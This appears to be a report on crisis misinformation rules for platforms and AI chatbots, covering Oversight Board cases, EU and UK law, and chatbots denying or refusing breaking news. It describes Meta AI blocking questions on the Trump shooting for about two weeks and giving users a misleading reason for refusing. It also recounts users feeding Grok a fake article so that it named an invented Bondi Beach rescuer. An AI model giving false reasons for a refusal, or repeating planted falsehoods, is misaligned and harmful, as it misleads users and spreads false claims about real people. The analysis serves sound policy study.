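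The Board recommended a new measure under the protocol to fund staff and tools to look for dangerous falsehoods during a crisis. At the time, Meta's enforcement depended on tips from outside partners, many of whom had complained to the Board that Meta was responding to them less. GMX reported that Meta promised a label within seven days. Meta had already disabled three accounts behind the page for fake identity and engagement abuse, which also removed the original post. It did so only after the Board asked who ran the page.

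The other ruling, the Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), concerned rules that were too strict. In late 2024, as the rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) advanced on Damascus, two Syrian users, one of them a self-described journalist, posted speeches by its leaders. HTS was on Meta's list of terrorist organizations, and Meta bars users from sharing such groups' communications unless they make clear that they are reporting on, discussing or condemning them. Meta removed both posts within minutes and penalized the accounts. HTS entered Damascus the day after the second post.

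A majority of the Board ordered Meta to restore the posts. Syrians living under a government that controlled the press needed to know where the fighting was heading, and the speeches provided that information. Meta's rules also favored the Assad government, because it could post freely and users could call for violence against listed groups but not against a regular army, regardless of what either had done. A minority disagreed because both posts relayed orders to kill and contained little that would help civilians stay safe.

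Meta loosened its rules for Syria, but only after the war. In February 2025 it issued temporary, confidential instructions that let users share official statements by the former HTS leader, who was by then the country's interim president. In May it also allowed positive references to him. The public learned of the instructions only when the Board announced the case. The Board held that secret rules fail the requirement that people be able to know what they may post, even though these rules gave users more freedom. It asked Meta to create a measure under its crisis protocol that could suspend some bans or penalties during a war, and to announce publicly each time it used the measure.

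### The EU's and the UK's crisis law

The EU's Digital Services Act lets a government body decide when platforms must respond to a crisis, a decision GIFCT and Meta make themselves under their own protocols. Article 36 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, recommends it, the Commission can order one or more of these companies to assess how their services contribute to the crisis, take proportionate measures of their own choosing and report back. The Commission must publish its decision and can require action for up to three months, which it may extend by up to three more if the Board recommends it again.

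Those limits partly address an objection from spring 2022, when European Digital Rights and other civil-liberties groups warned that the draft would let the Commission declare an EU-wide emergency on its own. The final text leaves the Commission in charge but requires it to wait for the regulators. That delay is acceptable in a war or a pandemic, but it makes Article 36 poorly suited to the first evening of an attack.

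To help companies prepare for crises, Article 48 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission encourage them to draw up, test and apply voluntary protocols. In these, companies might agree to display information from public authorities prominently. Each protocol must define what triggers it, each participant's role, and how participants decide when it starts and how long it lasts. It must also include safeguards for free expression and provide for a public report afterward. Signatories to the EU's separate code on disinformation also publish information in a shared online Transparency Centre during crises, according to a report Meta filed under the code.

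Ofcom's measures are recommendations, though they are often called a duty. The *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes*, from the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), explains their legal weight. A platform that follows the codes counts as complying with the Online Safety Act, while one that takes a different approach must be able to show that it works equally well. Ignoring a code does not by itself create liability, but courts and Ofcom must take the code into account where it is relevant.

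Ofcom's crisis protocol measures are probably in force, with an estimated start date of mid-October 2026. The government put the draft before Parliament on 18 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted statement on crisis protocol measures*. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom issues the text and it takes effect 21 days later, according to Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice*. The estimate assumes the same pace as a different Ofcom amendment, on intimate images shared without consent, which went to Parliament on 1 June and came into force on 30 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published draft consolidated illegal content codes of practice*.

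Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol criteria and internal assessment methodology* dates the start of work to 23 October 2024, less than three months after the riots, and the decision to 9 June 2026. Even at a regulator's accelerated pace, the process took more than 19 months, which shows why a crisis plan has to exist beforehand.

### The civil-liberties case against emergency rules

Critics of these rules ask who gets to declare an emergency. Protocol's *Twitter announces crisis misinformation policy in Ukraine* (2022) pointed out that Twitter had made itself responsible for deciding what was true and, perhaps harder, what counted as a crisis. Ofcom faced similar criticism when about 50 organizations and individuals commented on its measures. The measures had wide support, but some respondents found the definition of a crisis too broad, too narrow or too imprecise.

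Rule-makers can set fixed conditions for activating a crisis protocol, as GIFCT did, and accept that these will miss most events. Alternatively, they can grade the response by severity. Full Fact's *Framework for Information Incidents* proposes five levels, from ordinary conditions at Level 1 to rare events at Level 5 that require maximum cooperation. The charity concedes that judging severity is partly subjective. Still, a scale gives a company options between ignoring an event and declaring an emergency, and misjudging severity by one level does less damage than wrongly deciding whether to declare an emergency.

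Government pressure is harder to prevent through design. Under Ofcom's final version, platforms deciding whether a crisis has begun should consider any notice that the regulator sends at a minister's direction. The notice only requires a company to say publicly what it is doing, and the company still weighs it against its own indicators. Larger platforms should also set up a contact channel for the police. Neither step requires deleting posts, but a company that receives such a notice and hears from the police on the same evening, and knows that following the code counts as compliance, has a strong reason to remove borderline posts. According to IRIS Merlin, a European legal news service, Ofcom accepts that moderation mistakes may increase in a crisis but still considers the measures proportionate.

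Some of the content that platforms delete is evidence. A classifier can mistake a witness's video of a strike on a hospital for the gore that terrorists publish, and nobody can film the strike again. CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, summarizes an Oversight Board ruling that stressed preserving records of possible war crimes where journalists have little access. The GIFCT (2023) working group's handbook has a separate section on bystander footage. One option is to archive removed footage. The Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, which alerts companies to terrorist content, archives live streams and footage, according to the *Consultation Report* (2023) from GFMD, a network of media-development organizations. An archive can help a prosecutor years later, but it doesn't help a family deciding whether to leave a town. Another option is to show a warning instead of deleting the footage,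 as Twitter did.

The protection is also uneven. Six of GIFCT's nine Content Incident Protocols concerned attacks in the United States, and the others were in Germany, Türkiye and Finland. This is because the trigger is an attacker's video, whatever the number of dead. Under the new framework, only 5 of 29 activations were in the United States, and the list includes Niger, Indonesia and the Philippines. During the Israel-Iran war, Meta had fact-checkers in Israel but none in Iran. In the United States, it now relies less on fact-checkers and more on Community Notes, which users write. In March 2026 the Oversight Board warned that a uniform worldwide rollout of Community Notes risked real-world harm in conflict zones and repressive states (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*).

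Emergency rules also tend to stay in place. Twitter's COVID-19 rule lasted nearly three years, and Meta broadened its temporary instructions for Syria after three months. The EU's time limit is the strictest response. Ofcom's proposal to review a crisis after 90 days, even if it is ongoing, would at least make companies record what they have done. Full Fact had asked Ofcom to require written logs of key decisions, and the final version has platforms record them. Time limits are awkward in long wars, when a company may have good reasons to renew a measure many times, but each renewal then needs a stated reason and a named person responsible for it.

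There are few figures on wrongful removals. Twitter suspended more than 11,000 accounts and removed more than 97,000 pieces of content under its COVID-19 rule, but those totals do not show how many were mistakes. Meta can leave up a post that breaks its rules if the public interest outweighs the risk. It granted only 32 such exceptions in the year to June 2024, down from 69 and 68 in the two years before, and none in the months before Assad fell. The low numbers could mean that Meta makes few mistakes, but the Syrian posts suggest that reviewers may rarely consider whether to make an exception. Only Meta's policy team can grant one, and an automated system removed one of the two posts.

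A good test of a crisis protocol would compare error rates before, during and after its activation, by language and country. The Oversight Board asked for something similar in the Haifa case, but only for tools that detect AI-generated content. Without these figures, neither critics nor companies can show how much legitimate speech a protocol suppresses.

### What a model provider can use

A platform acts on a post that is already public, while a provider acts on a private request before anyone has seen the result, which changes both the evidence and the risk. In the Haifa case, Meta's evidence included a page posing as a news outlet, the words "Live now", hundreds of thousands of views, comments pointing out that the footage was fake, and a debunked copy elsewhere. A provider that received a request for a video of ruined apartment blocks would have had almost none of this evidence, and the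 request might have come from a forger, a novelist or a teacher.

Unlike a platform, a generative AI provider can act before a file is first copied. In one recommendation, the Oversight Board asked Meta, as a provider, to attach provenance marks and invisible watermarks to everything its own AI tools make. Other platforms could then label those files without guessing whether they were AI-generated, even if no one had declared a crisis.

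Twitter's main tools do not apply to a private chat, which has no recommendations to withhold or share counts to freeze. A provider could still adapt the warning notice by showing a live warning beside an answer. It could also use GIFCT's database to check whether an image that someone uploads for editing matches known footage of an attack. However, a hash cannot recognize a newly generated picture, and someone who uploads a real still from an attack may be a journalist.

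Shared alerts may be more useful to a provider than the database. A company that relied on GIFCT's advisories, or on something like Full Fact's levels, would not have to decide for itself which deaths amount to a crisis. It would still have to decide how to respond, but it could prepare that in advance. GIFCT's advisories cover attacks but not earthquakes or epidemics, so the provider would need other sources for those.

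The Turing comment describes a service much like a chatbot. In Taiwan, users of the messaging app LINE can send links to a bot, which compares them with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. If the bot finds no match, users can forward the link for a person to check. The service handled more than 230,000 submissions during the pandemic. Similarly, when a search finds only rumor, a provider's chatbot could pass the question to a fact-checker instead of answering from a stranger's post. The user would wait longer for an answer, but that is better than being given a wrong name.

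The three-month cap in Article 36 suits wars but is far too long for most rumors. The rumors in Zubiaga's study typically settled within a day, so a block on naming suspects might reasonably lapse after a day or two unless someone renews it. Wartime measures would need to last longer and be renewed publicly each time.

Overreach is harder to see in private chatbot conversations than on social media. When Meta deleted the Syrian posts, the users knew, appealed and eventually won, and the Board could examine the posts. A chatbot user who is refused sees only the refusal, and one whose answer leaves out a rebel group's statement may not notice the omission. If a provider adopted Meta's rule against passing on a listed group's words, it could not tell a family in the path of an advance what the rebels had announced. The duty to publish temporary rules, which the Board urged on Meta, is therefore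 more important for a provider than for a platform.

Ofcom's measures are unlikely to impose that duty. They apply to user-to-user services, where one person may encounter what another has generated, uploaded or shared, and a private conversation with a chatbot does not normally qualify. Features that let people publish their chats or images to other users could bring that part of a provider's service under the rules. For the rest of its service, the provider would adopt the crisis team, the written plan and the review afterward voluntarily.

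## Chatbots that refused or denied the news: Meta AI in 2024 and ChatGPT in 2026

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. In response, Meta programmed its chatbot, Meta AI, to stop answering questions about the shooting, but some answers still denied that it had happened. On 3 January 2026 ChatGPT denied another real event, the US capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, although nobody had blocked the subject.

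### Meta's two-week silence

Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice president for global policy, explained Meta AI's responses in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* on 30 July 2024. He wrote that chatbots answer from training data that ends before a breaking event, and that the hours after the shooting had also brought confusion, conflicting reports and conspiracy theories, including claims that the attempt on Trump's life never took place. Rather than risk a wrong answer, Meta had its chatbot give a generic reply that it couldn't provide any information. Meta had since updated the replies, Kaplan wrote, "but we should have done this sooner".

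He gave no dates for the block, but users' screenshots narrow them down. Cercone and Swann (2024), writing for PolitiFact, describe one that a user posted on 28 July. In it, Meta AI declined to answer a question about the assassination attempt and added that it did not always have the most up-to-date information. It then gave a detailed answer about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, including her announcement on 21 July, eight days after the shooting. When three PolitiFact staff members tried the same questions on 29 and 30 July, all three got a summary of the shooting. The block therefore probably lasted about two weeks, far longer than the typical false rumor in Zubiaga's study went unresolved.

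Meta AI also gave users a misleading reason for refusing. It cited old data, but it evidently had information more recent than the shooting, since it described the other candidate's latest news. It refused because Meta had told it to, and telling users about that restriction would have looked less suspicious.

Some questions got past the block. When one user asked why Meta AI had so much information about the Harris campaign and none about the shooting, it answered that the assassination attempt was a "fictional event". When another person asked whether the attempt was fictional, it replied that there "was no real assassination attempt on Donald Trump", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship* (2024). Neither question was a plain request for news about the shooting, which may be why the block missed them. A block has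 to recognize its subject however users word their questions. When it fails, the model answers from training data that doesn't include the event. Kaplan called these answers hallucinations, the industry's word for confident falsehoods, and said that they occurred in a small number of cases.

Trump urged his supporters to "go after Meta and Google" and accused both companies of trying to rig the election. On 14 August James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House committee, opened an investigation and asked Meta for internal documents on how it designs, reviews and updates the chatbot. Kaplan denied any bias but accepted that people could get that impression, which another mistake had strengthened. Fact-checkers had correctly labeled a doctored photograph in which Trump's Secret Service agents were smiling, and Meta's matching software then put the same label on the nearly identical original.

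Experts who spoke to Cercone and Swann did not believe either company was deliberately favoring a candidate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said that doing so could cause a political backlash and hurt the business. Meta's block still treated the candidates unequally, because it applied to the biggest news about one and to no news about the other.

Meta was also accused of censorship over a screenshot that, if genuine, shows a failed search rather than a deliberate refusal. *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt*, from DFRLab, a research lab that tracks online disinformation, describes the screenshot, in which Meta AI replied that it had searched for the latest on Trump and found nothing about an attempt on his life "today". Three accounts posted it, one of them accusing Meta of shameless censorship,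 and the posts drew more than 175,000 views in total.

### Google's rule against hypothetical violence

Google faced the same charge over autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a search. According to the House Oversight Committee, users who began typing about the assassination attempt saw suggestions about Harry Truman, Gerald Ford, Ronald Reagan and Archduke Franz Ferdinand, but not about Trump. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump, claimed on X that Google had a "search ban" on the candidate and asked whether this was election interference.

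Mark Isakowitz (2024), Google's vice president for government affairs, explained the missing suggestions in a letter of 12 August to the Republican senator Roger Marshall. Google does not let autocomplete suggest hypothetical political violence against current figures, although it allows suggestions about historical ones such as Truman. Few people would have objected to this rule before the shooting on 13 July. Afterwards the violence was no longer hypothetical, but the rule still applied. Isakowitz stressed that such protections are "not event-specific" and admitted that they had been out of date. Google began to roll out a fix on 29 July, sixteen days after the shooting. It said that the fix changed the system and affected many predictions, and that it had not corrected this one manually.

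Because of a separate bug, typing "president donald" brought up Donald Duck, and typing "President Ba" brought up "President Barbie" where users expected Barack Obama.

The Office of Senator Roger Marshall's *Senator Marshall Calls For Google CEO to Testify Before Congress* presents the letter as an admission that Google still classed the shooting as hypothetical days afterward, and treats this as censorship. Google replied that "no manual action was taken" against information about Trump, as quoted in ABC News' *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference*.

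Google's missing autocomplete suggestions did less harm than Meta's block because users could still type the whole question and get ordinary results. But people who saw only the missing suggestions could not tell whether the cause was an old rule or a new decision. The case also suggests that a company with standing rules still has to notice a crisis, since Google's rule was sound only until the day of the shooting, when the facts changed. A rule that depends on whether an event is hypothetical needs a quick way to record that the event has happened.

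### The denial of Maduro's capture

On the morning of 3 January 2026, Trump announced that US forces had captured Maduro and his wife. Fake photographs of Maduro in custody soon circulated (EBU Spotlight, *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*), so people had good reason to ask whether the story was real.

Within hours of the raid, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. It attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry who had been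 one of Barrett's sources, reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right. Their training data could not have included a raid that morning, so both must have used newer information, almost certainly from a search.

CJR concedes that the date makes Perplexity's answer technically accurate. But a reader would have remembered the rest of the answer, which blamed the story on misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. In CJR's view, such answers risk persuading users that somebody has manipulated them. Meta's users at least knew they had no answer, while Barrett received a false one and a reason to distrust the true reports.

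ChatGPT's later answers varied. A couple of hours after reading about the denial, Marcus found that OpenAI had apparently patched the problem. On 5 January the Tow Center put Wired's question to ChatGPT again, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. The same day, Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that ChatGPT had treated the capture as speculative while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, describes a long conversation in April in which ChatGPT still denied the capture, though this is one user's account.

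### How a chatbot decides to search

Search routing can fail at several points between the question and the answer.

1. The question reaches the system together with the earlier messages and, usually, today's date.
2. The system decides whether the model can answer from memory. A separate program may make this decision, or the model may make it by calling a search tool or not calling it.
3. Without a search, the model answers from its training data, in which Maduro is still in office.
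4. With a search, the model writes a query and a search engine returns pages.
5. The model picks some of the pages and writes an answer from them, sometimes after searching again.

ChatGPT's denial most likely began at step 2, where a model has to judge whether its information is out of date by using that same information. Its training data had Maduro in office, so a question about his capture could have been either news or a hoax. Claude had a similar problem earlier. The programmer Simon Willison explains that Anthropic had to state in Claude's instructions that Trump was president, because its training data included his false claim to have won in 2020 and it would otherwise deny that he held the office.

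The wording of a question also affects whether a chatbot searches the web. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 questions about details from news stories of 17 and 18 November 2025, along with 200 textbook questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast could usually tell the two kinds apart, and searched for only 1% of the textbook questions. They searched for 98% and 99% of the news questions that contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". Without a cue, the rates fell to 82% and 77%, which matters in a crisis because someone asking about sirens outside is unlikely to mention the year.

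Mistral Small, a model from a French company, searched on only 2% of the news questions that lacked a cue. When it did not search, it usually chose the option "not enough information". When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. A user of such a product would get no answer to a question that one search would have settled, even though nobody had blocked the topic. But the researchers had instructed the model to search only for current or obscure facts, which may have lowered its search rate, and they ran each question only once.

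When AI models answer questions about recent changes, more of their errors arise after they decide to search than from failing to search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, updated with tests from August 2026) tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 288 questions whose answers had changed since their training, such as who now holds a particular post. The models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions and got none right when they did not search. But their overall accuracy was only 61% to 71%, so many searches also ended in a wrong answer. In a sample of those failures, Kale traced most to badly written queries and poor sources, and comparatively few to misreading a good page.

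A simple alternative scored 85% to 91%, a gain of 19 to 25 percentage points. It sent every question to Google, had the same model summarize the top two results, and then had it answer from the summary. Always searching can't explain the whole gain, because the models had skipped the search on at most 12.5% of questions. The rest must come from the different search engine or the fixed way of querying it. Kale's questions also had settled, widely reported answers, so they were an easier test than the first hour of a crisis.

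Routing can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the news. A Perplexity spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question about Maduro as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

### Expected behavior or a defect

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model knows nothing about events after its training cutoff. Marcus similarly argues that a pure language model is inevitably stuck in the past, and that companies use large numbers of people to fix each failure as it appears, without disclosing the fixes. On this view, users should expect the same error the next time something unexpected happens.

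CJR's article argues that the training cutoff can't explain ChatGPT's outdated answer. If it did, ChatGPT would have given that answer every time, but two days later it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the difference was whether ChatGPT searched. OpenAI's marketing promises that ChatGPT will choose to search based on what people ask, and CJR calls its failure to do so on a simple question about current events a product defect.

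The two-day gap weakens this argument. OpenAI may have intervened by hand, as Marcus suspected, and by 5 January far more pages about the capture were online. One retest can't distinguish these explanations from inconsistent routing. The answers from 3 January are better evidence, because Claude and Gemini also have knowledge cutoffs but answered correctly that day, when accurate reports were already available. The difference must have come from what the companies had built around their models.

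Marcus is right about models, but Barrett was using a finished product with a search tool. A predictable error can also still be a defect. If providers can predict that a model will deny surprising news, that is a reason for them to force a search rather than leave the checking to users, who often can't tell in advance which questions will trigger a search. Better average performance makes the remaining errors harder for users to guard against. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that a system that fails 5% of the time encourages people to rely on it in a way that one that fails 30% of the time does not.

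### What each remedy does in the first hours

In the hypothetical street market attack, used here for comparison, users ask during the first two hours whether there has been an attack, whether the central station is shut and who the driver was. The rumor that the station is shut proves true, while the rumor about the driver's identity proves false.

| What the provider does | "Was there an attack?" | "Is the station shut?" | "Who did it?" |
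|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | May deny it | May guess | May deny the attack or repeat the wrong name |
| Blocks the topic | No answer | No answer | No answer, so no wrong name |
| Forces a search | Yes, once a report is online | Repeats the rumor, correctly | May repeat the wrong name |
| Adds a live warning only | The notice reveals an event that the answer may deny | The same guess, with a caution | The same wrong name, with a caution |
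| Adds a written notice to the system prompt | Yes | No help unless the notice covers it | Can answer that police have named nobody |

Blocking a topic protects people who have been wrongly identified, even when the model cannot search. Meta also had some reason to fear what its chatbot might write. The day after the Trump shooting, an X user posted that Grok had rated a supposed link between the gunman and the investment company BlackRock as very unlikely to be a coincidence. The user presented this as proof of "an inside job", according to DFRLab, and the post drew more than 428,000 views.

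Blocking a topic withholds the true answer from everyone who needs it. A person deciding whether to walk to the station gets no help, and a person who has heard only rumors can't learn that the attack is real. Meta's block was hard to justify on 13 July and impossible to justify on 28 July, when the basic facts had been public for two weeks. With little loss of accuracy, Meta could have used a fixed reply written by a person, saying that somebody had shot at Trump and that Meta AI was not answering further questions for the moment, with a link to a news agency. When Gemini refused election questions, it had at least suggested a Google search.

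Blocks are easiest to defend when they cover one narrow question. Declining to name a suspect until the police do does little harm, because few people need the name in the first hour. Blocking questions about roads, stations and hospitals is harder to defend, because an hour's delay can make the answer useless.

Forcing a search means the chatbot no longer decides whether to search, the step that probably failed on 3 January. In February 2026 Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC stories. In a comparison with search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. The results probably overstate how well chatbots would do in a crisis. Each question came from a published BBC article and gave the current date, so the chatbots always had reporting to find and a cue to search. When the team removed the answer options, scores fell by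 another 16 to 17 points.

Accuracy was also lower for questions from BBC Hindi, at 79% compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services, and every model did worst in Hindi. The chatbots understood the questions but often found English-language pages that gave different details. After an attack in a small Indian town, a chatbot forced to search could therefore find a foreign summary even though local reporters already had the facts.

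Searching also helps less when the question contains a rumor. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) altered one detail in questions about US and Canadian news, as if the user had misremembered a headline. Four leading models scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions but 19% to 70% on the altered ones, with GPT-5 lowest and Grok 4 highest. A chatbot has to reject false premises without rejecting true ones that sound invented, as the capture of a president did. Making chatbots more skeptical would help with the altered questions but make denials like ChatGPT's more likely.

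In an information void, there may be no page with the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved models' responses to answerable questions but made them worse at declining unanswerable ones. Models declined much more reliably when the results included a page showing that no answer existed. A short police statement that officers have not identified the driver could serve as such a page. If the police publish it only on social media, a provider could add the same sentence to its system prompt.

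Cost is a weak objection to forced searches during a crisis. Kale put it at about one cent per question, at the prices OpenAI and Anthropic charge developers. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so one extra search per user each week would cost about $8 million a week at that price, and presumably less at OpenAI's own cost. Forcing searches only for questions about one city, for one day, would cost a tiny fraction of this. The delay matters more to users, but waiting a few seconds is better than being told that a real attack never happened.

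A live warning alone does not change the chatbot's answers. Perplexity's reply included a date but was still misleading. A general notice that the chatbot may be out of date would not have corrected "That didn't happen." A notice that names the event is more useful because it confirms that something is happening, even if the answer below denies it. Users also can't rely on the model to signal when its answer may be wrong. When Kale had the models rate their own confidence, the ratings matched their accuracy less well with search on, because the models had become overconfident.

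The event-specific versions of these remedies require someone at the company to notice the event first, but a general rule to search before answering any question about the present does not.

### What providers have changed

Anthropic seems to have adopted such a rule. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* (elvec1o, 2026) reproduces what it says is a leaked copy of the instructions in Claude's app from 17 April 2026, though Anthropic has not confirmed it. A new section at the top tells Claude to search before every factual question about the present-day world, and adds that "confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search". If the copy is genuine, the rule means that the decision to search no longer depends on the model's own sense of what it knows, which is where step 2 goes wrong.

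Users can't check it against the prompts Anthropic publishes, because they leave out the instructions for tools such as web search. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that this was still true in September. When he questioned Claude Fable 5.1, it described separate blocks of instructions, including web search guidelines, that were missing from the published page. A model's description of its own instructions is imperfect evidence, but this one fits what Willison found in April, when the published prompt lacked the tool descriptions.

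Anthropic publishes its written notices, including one that instructs Claude not to deny that two of the company's models were suspended. The company evidently expects that a model would otherwise deny events it has no record of.

In August, Kale tested two Claude models through the API, where the app's instructions don't apply. Without encouragement to search, they skipped the search on 6% and 9% of the questions that needed one. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini skipped it on 8% and 12.5%. Newer models have since come out, so current rates may be lower.

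Less is known about the routing in ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Marcus's retest suggests that OpenAI fixed the answer about Maduro within hours, but correcting one answer would not make ChatGPT search when the next surprising event happens. CJR expects that the undisclosed routing process changes constantly. A provider could change its rules for news, or reverse a change, and outsiders would find out only by asking the chatbot about the next event while it was still happening.

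## Grok as a fact-checker in the Israel-Iran war and after the Bondi Beach attack

A search would probably have kept ChatGPT from denying Maduro's capture, but searching helps only if it finds accurate pages on the right subject. In several crises during 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on X, gave false answers even though it drew on news reports and posts about the event.

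X users tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. The reply usually appears within seconds, publicly beneath the question. *Fact-check?* (2026), a paper on how people correct one another online, cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its competitor Perplexity between February and September 2025.

### What DFRLab counted

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* covers the first days of the June 2025 war. The lab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. It then instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to flag posts that referred to the conflict directly, such as by mentioning missile strikes, or indirectly, such as by mentioning regional tensions or groups allied with Iran. The model flagged nearly 130,000 posts.

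The researchers then used software to group the flagged posts by topic. The largest group, almost half of the posts, dealt with verification: whether a video was real, footage was old, or a rumor was true. Grok therefore published roughly 65,000 such posts in four days.

These figures show how much people relied on Grok. GPT-4.1 sorted the posts by subject but did not check their accuracy, so the study gives no error rate for the 130,000. The researchers assessed accuracy only by reading Grok's replies about a handful of viral posts and accounts.

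### 312 answers about one fake airport

After Iran's first strikes on Israel, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, claiming it showed Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv. The video drew more than 6.8 million views. The uploader insisted that it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. He tagged Grok himself, and it contradicted him. Users then tagged Grok 353 times under the post, and it replied 312 times.

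The replies varied widely, sometimes within the same minute. Before a correction appeared under the post, 31% of them confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Another 3% confirmed damage but placed it at a different airport. Some replies attributed the destruction to a Houthi missile that had hit Ben Gurion six weeks earlier, on 4 May. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also incorrectly reported that the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

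An error rate of 31% is worse in a public thread than in private chats, because anyone who wants to believe the video can look for a false reply to quote. If each reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the damage, three people asking would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation, and ten people would have a 98% chance. However, *Fact-check?* summarizes an analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, which found that its answers often reach only small audiences. A false reply probably does most of its harm when somebody shares it elsewhere.

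Grok's answers improved after a Community Note appeared, a user-written correction that X shows only after other users have rated it. The earliest screenshot of the note is from 14:39 Eastern time, and Grok began citing the note at 14:40. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few replies still called the footage real.

The note helped because it was about this particular video. Until then, Grok had only the frames, which it misread, and general news about airports and missiles. The note's writers had checked the video, and Grok repeated their conclusion. Most doubtful posts get no such help, since the same analysis of 169,137 exchanges found little overlap between the posts users ask Grok about and those that receive notes.

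### Accurate reports, fake footage

Another AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok repeatedly said the video appeared to be real, based on reporting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The outlets correctly reported that Iran was firing missiles at Israel, but their reports didn't establish whether this video showed one of the strikes.

Old or misplaced footage can mislead a chatbot in the same way. During the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Grok identified old video from a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase, according to Stockwell. In March 2026 a post on X presented a large fire near Glasgow Central Station as a scene from Tel Aviv. Grok repeated the false location and described firefighters at work in a Tel Aviv building, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage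 of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). It also insisted that a genuine photograph of the fire was made with AI.

Other AI tools have made similar mistakes. In November 2025, after an attack on a train near Huntingdon in England, someone circulated an AI-generated picture of an injured man in a carriage. Google Lens, Google's image search tool, produced an AI summary that called it a "still from a BBC news report" and linked to a real BBC article about the attack. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* (2025) notes that Grok had also called the picture genuine. During the Israel-Iran war, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly told NPR (2025) that an image was not from the current conflict, but then wrongly attributed it to other military operations.

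Grok handled one wartime rumor well. On 13 June a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. Its author had posted the same thing earlier as an April Fool's joke, but this time more than four million people saw it. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies and found that it consistently said it could not verify the claim. A written claim may be easier to handle than footage. A search would have found no credible report of the general's defection but many of a strike on Tel Aviv.

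Grok was less consistent about who ran an account. It called Daily Iran Military "the official account of Iran's military" in one reply and said it was not official in another. The account's owner had bought a blue checkmark, which may have added to the confusion. A rule that favors official sources can't work if the chatbot can't identify official accounts.

### The invented rescuer at Bondi Beach

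In December 2025 two gunmen opened fire on a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. Ahmed al Ahmed, a 43-year-old tobacconist, wrestled a gun away from one of them and was shot. Grok repeatedly credited the rescue to "Edward Crabtree", a fictitious Sydney IT worker.

The false name came from a website called The Daily. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, found that the website had been registered on the day of the attack. The Daily appeared to be AI-generated. Its only other working article was a fake story about a climate summit, and its remaining links led nowhere. A privacy service in Iceland hid the owner's contact details.

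Two users who objected to a viral post praising Ahmed tried to get Grok to credit someone else. One told Grok to give the hero's "real name", and at first it answered correctly. The other then gave it the text of the fake article, and Grok replied that Crabtree had pinned the gunman down after being shot twice, that the prime minister had visited him, and that he was in line for a bravery medal. Other accounts tried the same tactic with mixed success.

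Grok then repeated the false name, Crabtree, in other conversations, including with a confused user beneath a post celebrating Ahmed and with someone asking about making a children's book. Neither Information Age nor xAI explained how the name spread. Grok may have found the fake article itself, or read its own earlier replies, which are public posts on X. Its answers gradually improved after users began correcting it early Monday, but it still occasionally named Crabtree.

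AFP reported other errors by Grok about the same attack. Grok described the verified clip of Ahmed tackling the gunman as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree, and suggested that it might be staged. It misidentified Ahmed in a picture as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, citing CNN among other outlets. It also attributed another scene from the attack to a tropical cyclone earlier that year, and withdrew the claim only when a user pressed it to look again.

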